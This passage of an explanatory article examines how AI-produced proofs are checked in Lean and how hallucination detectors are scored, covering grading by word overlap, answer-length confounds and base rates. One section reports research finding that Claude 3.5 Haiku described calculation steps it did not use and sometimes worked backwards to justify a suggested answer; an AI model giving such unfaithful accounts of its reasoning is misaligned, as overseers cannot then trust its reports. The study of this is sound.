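The unformalised results are the main worry. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. But some manuscripts with Lean code also have unverified main theorems. The Xena Project, a blog on formal mathematics, found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the manuscript's main theorem (quoted by theHigherGeometer, 2026, on the social network Mathstodon). One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive but lesser result. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the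 full conjecture.

Sometimes the formal version omits a condition. A manuscript on hyperbolic geometry requires a two-dimensional shape, but its formal version does not. Qiu and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its documentation. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), an outside catalogue of 38 of the families, marks 19 as having a formalised main result. These labels mostly record what the files contain and were assigned without checking that the code runs.

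### A correct proof next to a different one

Even when the theorem matches, the formal proof need not follow the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a short example. The task is to prove that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. The written proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are nonnegative. Both claims are wrong: at x = 0 the product is −1, whereas p(0) is 1. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean, it found the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted. The theorem is true and the formal proof is valid, but the user's faulty step is still there, and the successful check gives no sign of it.

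The usual procedure encourages a model to repair errors in a written argument while translating it into Lean. The model rewrites its translation until Lean accepts it, and a proof that fixes an error counts as a success just as much as one that follows the original. A successful check can therefore hide a mistake in the written argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found comparable differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI published both versions in September 2026. In one lemma, the paper controls m derivatives of a solution by assuming control of m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it assumes control of m + 5, and its proof uses a different infinite sum. The paper also bounds a pressure term by one quantity, while the Lean proof adds a second and uses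 a substantially different argument.

These differences are in intermediate steps. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean check is no evidence that the written proof is right, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

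They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. This rules out a translator that works perfectly on every text. The proof doesn't establish how often translators fail on ordinary papers. GPT-6 Astra took about three minutes to describe each of the two Navier–Stokes discrepancies once it was pointed to the right passage.

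*KAPPA* is designed to close both gaps. Its strictest verdict requires that the formal statement be reviewed before proving begins, that it not change afterwards, and that the proof follow the same route as the paper being checked. When something fails, the record shows whether the fault is in the paper or the translation, so a translation error doesn't count against the paper. A reviewer must still judge whether the prose and code match, and the kernel can't check that judgement.

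### When the written steps did not produce the answer

Researchers call a reasoning trace unfaithful when it differs from the model's internal computation, much as OpenAI's paper differs from its Lean code. A model asked about the price might have learned that a 20% cut and a 20% rise leave a price 4% lower, reach that answer immediately, and then write a derivation to fit. A step verifier would correctly accept the derivation, but it would be checking only the text, not the process that produced the answer.

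Anthropic's researchers traced the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the reasoning it described did not always match its computation. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had actually estimated the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When the researchers gave it a hard calculation with a suggested answer, the model sometimes worked backwards, writing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

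If the suggestion in such a case is wrong, a verifier may well find a bad step, but correcting that step would not remove the cause of the error, which isn't in the text. If the suggestion is right, every step may be valid, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model can solve similar problems without help. A handful of traced examples can't show how often either happens.

Changing a step is a rough test of whether the model depends on it. A researcher could alter step 2 of the price trace so that the cut leaves 70 instead of 80, and have the model continue. If it gives a final price of 84, it is using the written figure. If it still gives 96, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model got it from elsewhere or corrected the altered figure without writing the correction down.

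Whether a model's written steps need to be the ones that produced its answer depends on what the reader wants from them. A valid proof establishes its theorem even if the model arrived at it by guesswork, but someone deciding whether to trust the model's next answer needs the steps to show how it reached this one.

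## How should a detector's reported score be read?

An AUROC measures how well a detector's scores match labels that mark each answer right or wrong. The same detector can get a very different AUROC if another grader supplies the labels or the test contains another mix of errors. Users also need to know how many of the detector's warnings will be false alarms, which even an accurate AUROC doesn't measure.

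### Grading by word overlap

Tests of detectors often use tens of thousands of answers, too many for people to grade, so a program usually compares each one with a reference answer. Many researchers have used ROUGE-L, a measure originally meant for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has ℓ words, the answer n and the reference m, then

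ROUGE-L F1 = 2ℓ / (n + m)

An answer counts as wrong if it scores below a threshold such as 0.3. Suppose the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference is "1813", and a model replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of the reply's twelve words matches the reference, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15, and counts as wrong. With a one-word reference, every correct answer of six or more words counts as wrong. The false answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and counts as correct.

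In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how much the grading method matters. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, then graded every answer twice, once by word overlap and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Mistral's accuracy on NQ-Open was 7.8% when graded by word overlap and 39.0% when graded by GPT-4o-mini.

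Three people also graded 200 of Mistral's answers. The table shows how well each automatic grader picked out the answers that people considered wrong.

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 | 0.96 |

Six in ten of the answers that word overlap marked wrong were therefore right. That proportion is higher than in ordinary use, because Janiak and colleagues chose answers on which the two graders disagreed. The sample must also include some agreements, because otherwise exactly one grader would catch each wrong answer and the two recalls would add up to 1, which they don't. On the full set of answers, the precision of word overlap, measured against the judge's verdicts, averaged 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama.

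Janiak and colleagues count a refusal as a hallucination in the judge's labels. When the prompt included five worked examples, Llama refused to answer 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions. These refusals made up more than a quarter of the answers labeled wrong, and a detector got credit for flagging them.

The next table shows how the choice of grader affected AUROC, averaged over the three question sets. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's tokens are on average.

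| Suspicion score | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, judge | Llama, word overlap | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Length-adjusted entropy | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| EigenScore | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Length of the answer | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop in AUROC, from 0.852 to 0.584, for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. That percentage divides the difference by the lower score; dividing by the higher score gives 31%. Because guessing scores 0.5, perplexity's margin over guessing is a better measure than either percentage. That margin shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

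Semantic entropy was among the steadier methods, and it had the highest average for both models when the judge graded the answers. This criticism applies more to its earliest results than to its best-known ones, because Kuhn and colleagues graded answers by word overlap in 2023, whereas the *Nature* paper, which reported an average of 0.79, used GPT-4 to grade them.

### How answer length inflates a score

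Answer length scored higher than every detector in the table when word overlap was used to grade the answers. A small example shows how a useless signal can score well. Suppose a test has 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and half of each group are long. Length is then unrelated to truth, so a detector that flags long answers should have an AUROC of 0.5. If the grader marks every long answer wrong and grades the short ones correctly, it accepts 25 answers, all short, and rejects 75, of which 50 are long. When each rejected answer is compared with each accepted one, the detector ranks two-thirds of the pairs correctly and ties on the rest. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 2/3 + 1/6, or 0.83.

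Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that grading mistakes distort the ranking of detectors when they correlate with the detectors' scores. Mistakes unrelated to the scores are less harmful. Let A be the AUROC with perfect labels, a the share of accepted answers that are really wrong, and b the share of rejected answers that are really right. If the mistakes are random, then

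measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

With a and b both at 10%, a true score of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and a true score of 0.7 becomes 0.66. Every detector's score moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the ranking of detectors stays the same. Mistakes in entity labels, such as those in Obeso and colleagues' data, would have this milder effect only if they were unrelated to the probe's score.

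Santilli and colleagues compared eight detectors under seven graders, using four models and four question sets. They had four people label each of 450 answers, and model-based graders matched these human labels most closely. Answer length, used as a detector score, was competitive with real detectors under graders that compare words or text embeddings, but came last under model-based graders.

Counting only how much of the reference appears in the answer removes the penalty for length. But a model can then pass by hedging, since "Honolulu, Chicago or New York" contains the right birthplace. A model judge can also inflate the detector's score if the same model serves as the detector, because its mistakes in the two roles may coincide. Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

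Janiak and colleagues demonstrated this more directly by duplicating sentences in Mistral's answers, which changed the answers' length but none of their facts. On NQ-Open, the AUROC under word overlap rose from 0.85 with no repetition to 0.96 with four repeats.

Length is only partly an artefact, however, because wrong answers also tended to be longer under the judge's labels. Length alone still reached 0.64 under those labels, ahead of perplexity for Mistral. When the prompt included worked examples, the average length of ten sampled answers scored 0.71 for Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.73. Semantic entropy had the higher average for both models, with and without worked examples, but length can match or exceed it on some question sets, as *The Illusion of Progress* claims.

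A detector can also be measuring answer length indirectly. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy. Comparing right and wrong answers of equal length would show how much each detector adds beyond length.

Researchers who prompted their models for short answers can partly defend their reported scores. With worked examples in the prompt, perplexity's average score as a detector was 0.78 for Llama under either grader, so word overlap did not exaggerate the detector's performance. For Mistral, the average still fell from 0.78 under word overlap to about 0.64 under the other grader.

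### How the mix of errors hides failure

Even perfect labels produce a single average over whatever errors the test contains. If every type of error faces the same right answers, then

overall AUROC = Σ wₜAₜ

where wₜ is the share of errors of type t and Aₜ is the detector's AUROC on that type. Suppose a detector scores 0.5 on false claims about real entities, which make up 25% of the errors, and 0.9 on invented entities, which make up the other 75%. Its overall AUROC is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.80. A detector that scored 0.80 on both types would have the same average, although the first one is guessing on a quarter of the errors.

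Cheang and colleagues' results show this with real errors. Agreement between five sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.84 on unassociated hallucinations but 0.62 on associated ones, which made up 16% of LLaMA's errors. The weighted average is 0.80, so reporting only the total would hide the weak result. A total would also hide poor detection of self-consistent errors, on which semantic entropy does about as well as guessing or worse.

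### From a score to a decision

A user has to choose a threshold and then handle the claims the detector flags. Suppose a detector catches 70% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, and a user applies it to two collections of 1,000 claims each.

| | 100 false claims | 20 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 70 | 14 |
| False claims missed | 30 | 6 |
| True claims flagged | 90 | 98 |
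| Share of flags that are correct | 44% | 12.5% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, and its AUROC is the same, because AUROC compares one wrong claim with one right claim however many there are of each. What changes is the share of false claims before any checking, called the base rate. In terms of odds,

odds that a flagged claim is false = odds before the flag × recall / false positive rate

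In this example, recall divided by the false positive rate is 7, so a warning multiplies the odds that a claim is false by 7. If 100 of 1,000 claims are false, a warning raises those odds from 1:9 to 7:9. If only 20 are false, it raises them from 1:49 to 1:7. The same detector's warnings are therefore less reliable when the model is more accurate, provided the recall and false positive rate don't change.

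The 98 false alarms matter little if each one triggers an automatic search, but they matter a great deal if the system withholds the claim or asks a doctor to review it. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 1.4%, with no loss of recall, for half the flags in the second collection to be correct.

AUROC doesn't show whether a detector can catch most wrong answers without flagging right ones. Suppose detector A scores 60% of wrong answers above every right answer and ranks the rest randomly among the right answers. Detector B scores 60% of right answers below every wrong answer and ranks the rest randomly among the wrong answers. Both have an AUROC of 0.80, but only A can flag 60% of wrong answers without flagging any right ones.

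| False positive rate | Errors caught by A | Errors caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 64% | 25% |
| 40% | 76% | 100% |

If 20 of 1,000 claims are false, A can catch 12 of them with no false alarms, while B would usually catch one or none even with about ten false alarms. B is better for deciding which claims need no further check, since it can clear 588 of the 980 true claims without clearing any false ones.

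The ranking of real detectors can also depend on the metric. On Obeso and colleagues' MATH test, the LoRA probe had a slightly higher AUROC than the linear probe, but the linear probe caught more errors at a 10% false positive rate.

### Sixteen detectors on seventeen datasets

Detectors are easier to compare when they score the same answers and are evaluated against the same labels. *OpenHalDet*, from June 2026, compares 16 methods this way on 17 datasets. GPT-4o-mini supplies the labels, and the benchmark leaves out refusals instead of counting them as errors. The table shows the method with the highest AUROC for each task and model.

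SAPLMA, PRISM and MIND are probes on hidden states. SAPLMA and PRISM train on answers labelled right or wrong, while MIND trains without such labels. Self-evaluation is a form of P(True).

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | PRISM, 0.82 | MIND, 0.78 | SAPLMA, 0.81 | MIND, 0.78 |
| Summaries | PRISM, 0.68 | SelfCheckGPT (entailment), 0.70 | MIND, 0.67 | PRISM, 0.67 |
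| Mathematics | MIND, 0.84 | MIND, 0.79 | Self-evaluation, 0.77 | Length-adjusted entropy, 0.83 |
| Theorem-based science | PRISM, 0.81 | MIND, 0.81 | MIND, 0.79 | MIND, 0.81 |
| Code | EigenScore, 0.72 | Self-evaluation, 0.77 | Self-evaluation, 0.65 | Semantic entropy probe, 0.69 |
| Tool use | SAPLMA, 0.93 | MIND, 0.88 | SAPLMA, 0.90 | SAPLMA, 0.88 |

Probes lead on question answering and tool use for all four models, but the order changes considerably on reasoning tasks. On Qwen3-14B, lexical similarity between samples ranks 12th of 17 scores on question answering (the 17 include two versions of SelfCheckGPT) and second on mathematics. SAPLMA falls from second to eighth. MIND falls from first to fifth, about three points (on a scale of 100) below the best mathematics score.

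Detectors that read a model's hidden states aren't necessarily better than other detectors. On Llama-3.2-3B, they averaged 0.66 over all tasks, about the same as methods that use token probabilities or only text. Scores varied far more between individual methods than between these groups, from 0.57 for a probe called CCS to 0.75 for MIND.

The comparison in *OpenHalDet* gives supervised probes an advantage because it splits each dataset into training, validation and test questions, so a probe trains on the same kind of question it is tested on. Users often have no labelled answers to the kind of question they want to check. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that every method they analysed performed close to random on unfamiliar data, and that a spurious correlation explained much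 of the leading detectors' success on RAGTruth, a set of answers written from retrieved documents. After they controlled for this correlation, those detectors did no better than supervised linear probes.

The labels also limit what the reasoning results can show. GPT-4o-mini is instructed to compare each response with reference answers, so a solution that reaches the right answer through an invalid step can count as correct. For code, running the program against tests would be a more direct check than asking a model to judge it.

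*OpenHalDet* measures the time a detector needs for 100 answers, including the time to generate any extra text. On Llama-3.2-3B, methods that sample repeatedly were consistently slower than those that reuse a single answer. The extra samples helped less on question answering than on reasoning and code. A probe is fast by this measure, but the measured time doesn't include labelling its training answers.

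### A smaller comparison and its pooled scores

*HalluScan*, from May 2026, tests six detectors on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions from each of three sets. The table gives the AUROC of the two best detectors. In self-evaluation here, the model rates its own claims from 1 to 10, and self-consistency measures agreement between five samples.

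| Questions | Wrong answers, out of 200 | Self-evaluation | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 186 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Natural Questions | 148 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| ARC-Challenge: school science | 5 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| All three together | 339 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

*HalluScan* recommends self-evaluation because of its pooled score in the last row, although self-consistency did better on two of the three sets. The weighted average for types of error doesn't apply to this row, because the right answers also differ between sets. A detector can raise its pooled score by telling the sets apart. A score based only on which set a question came from, with TruthfulQA highest and ARC-Challenge lowest, would have a pooled AUROC of 0.91.

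The 0.93 for self-consistency is no more reliable, because it rests on five wrong answers, all from SmolLM2-1.7B. Among that model's answers to the ARC-Challenge questions, self-consistency scored 0.78. The higher figure comes partly from comparing those five errors with other models' correct answers, which tended to be more consistent.

Three other detectors, including semantic entropy, tended to give right answers higher suspicion scores than wrong ones. *HalluScan* reverses their scores before reporting results. Deciding whether to reverse them requires labelled answers, so a user without any couldn't know whether a high score suggests a right or wrong answer. Even after the reversal, semantic entropy's result was only 0.53, and that of a detector that retrieves outside evidence was 0.45. The retrieval detector gave nearly every answer a suspicion score of about 0.94, so its result probably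 reflects this particular implementation more than the value of retrieval.

Thresholds did not transfer well either. *HalluScan* chose thresholds that maximised F1 on TruthfulQA or Natural Questions, but their average F1 on ARC-Challenge, where errors were rare, was only 0.06. On TruthfulQA and Natural Questions, where errors were common, F1 was between 0.82 and 0.85. This was no better than flagging every answer, which would have scored 0.96 on TruthfulQA and 0.85 on Natural Questions.

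Self-evaluation and self-consistency each needed five extra runs of the model per question. A detector that used only a small entailment model needed none and had an AUROC of 0.58. *HalluScan* proposes choosing among these three detectors according to a question's estimated risk, and reports an AUROC of about 0.63 with an average of three runs per question. It calculated that figure by averaging the three detectors' AUROCs, weighted by how often the system would use each, rather than by testing the combined system.

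### What a sound test reports

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, drew up a list of properties that a benchmark for detectors should have and found no existing benchmark with all of them. The largest gaps were tests with long retrieved documents and realistic labelling mistakes for testing how well detectors cope with them. For a reader who wants to judge a published score, a sound test gives at least the following:

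- who or what graded the answers, how often people agreed with the grader on a random sample, and how refusals counted;
- the AUROC of simple baselines on the same answers, such as answer length and the subject's popularity;
- separate results for invented entities, false claims about real entities and reasoning errors, each against the same right answers, with the number of errors and a confidence interval;
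- the share of errors caught at a low false positive rate, with a threshold chosen on other data, and the base rate in the setting where people will use the detector;
- results on questions and models that played no part in training or tuning the detector;
- the full cost, including extra samples, searches and labelled examples.
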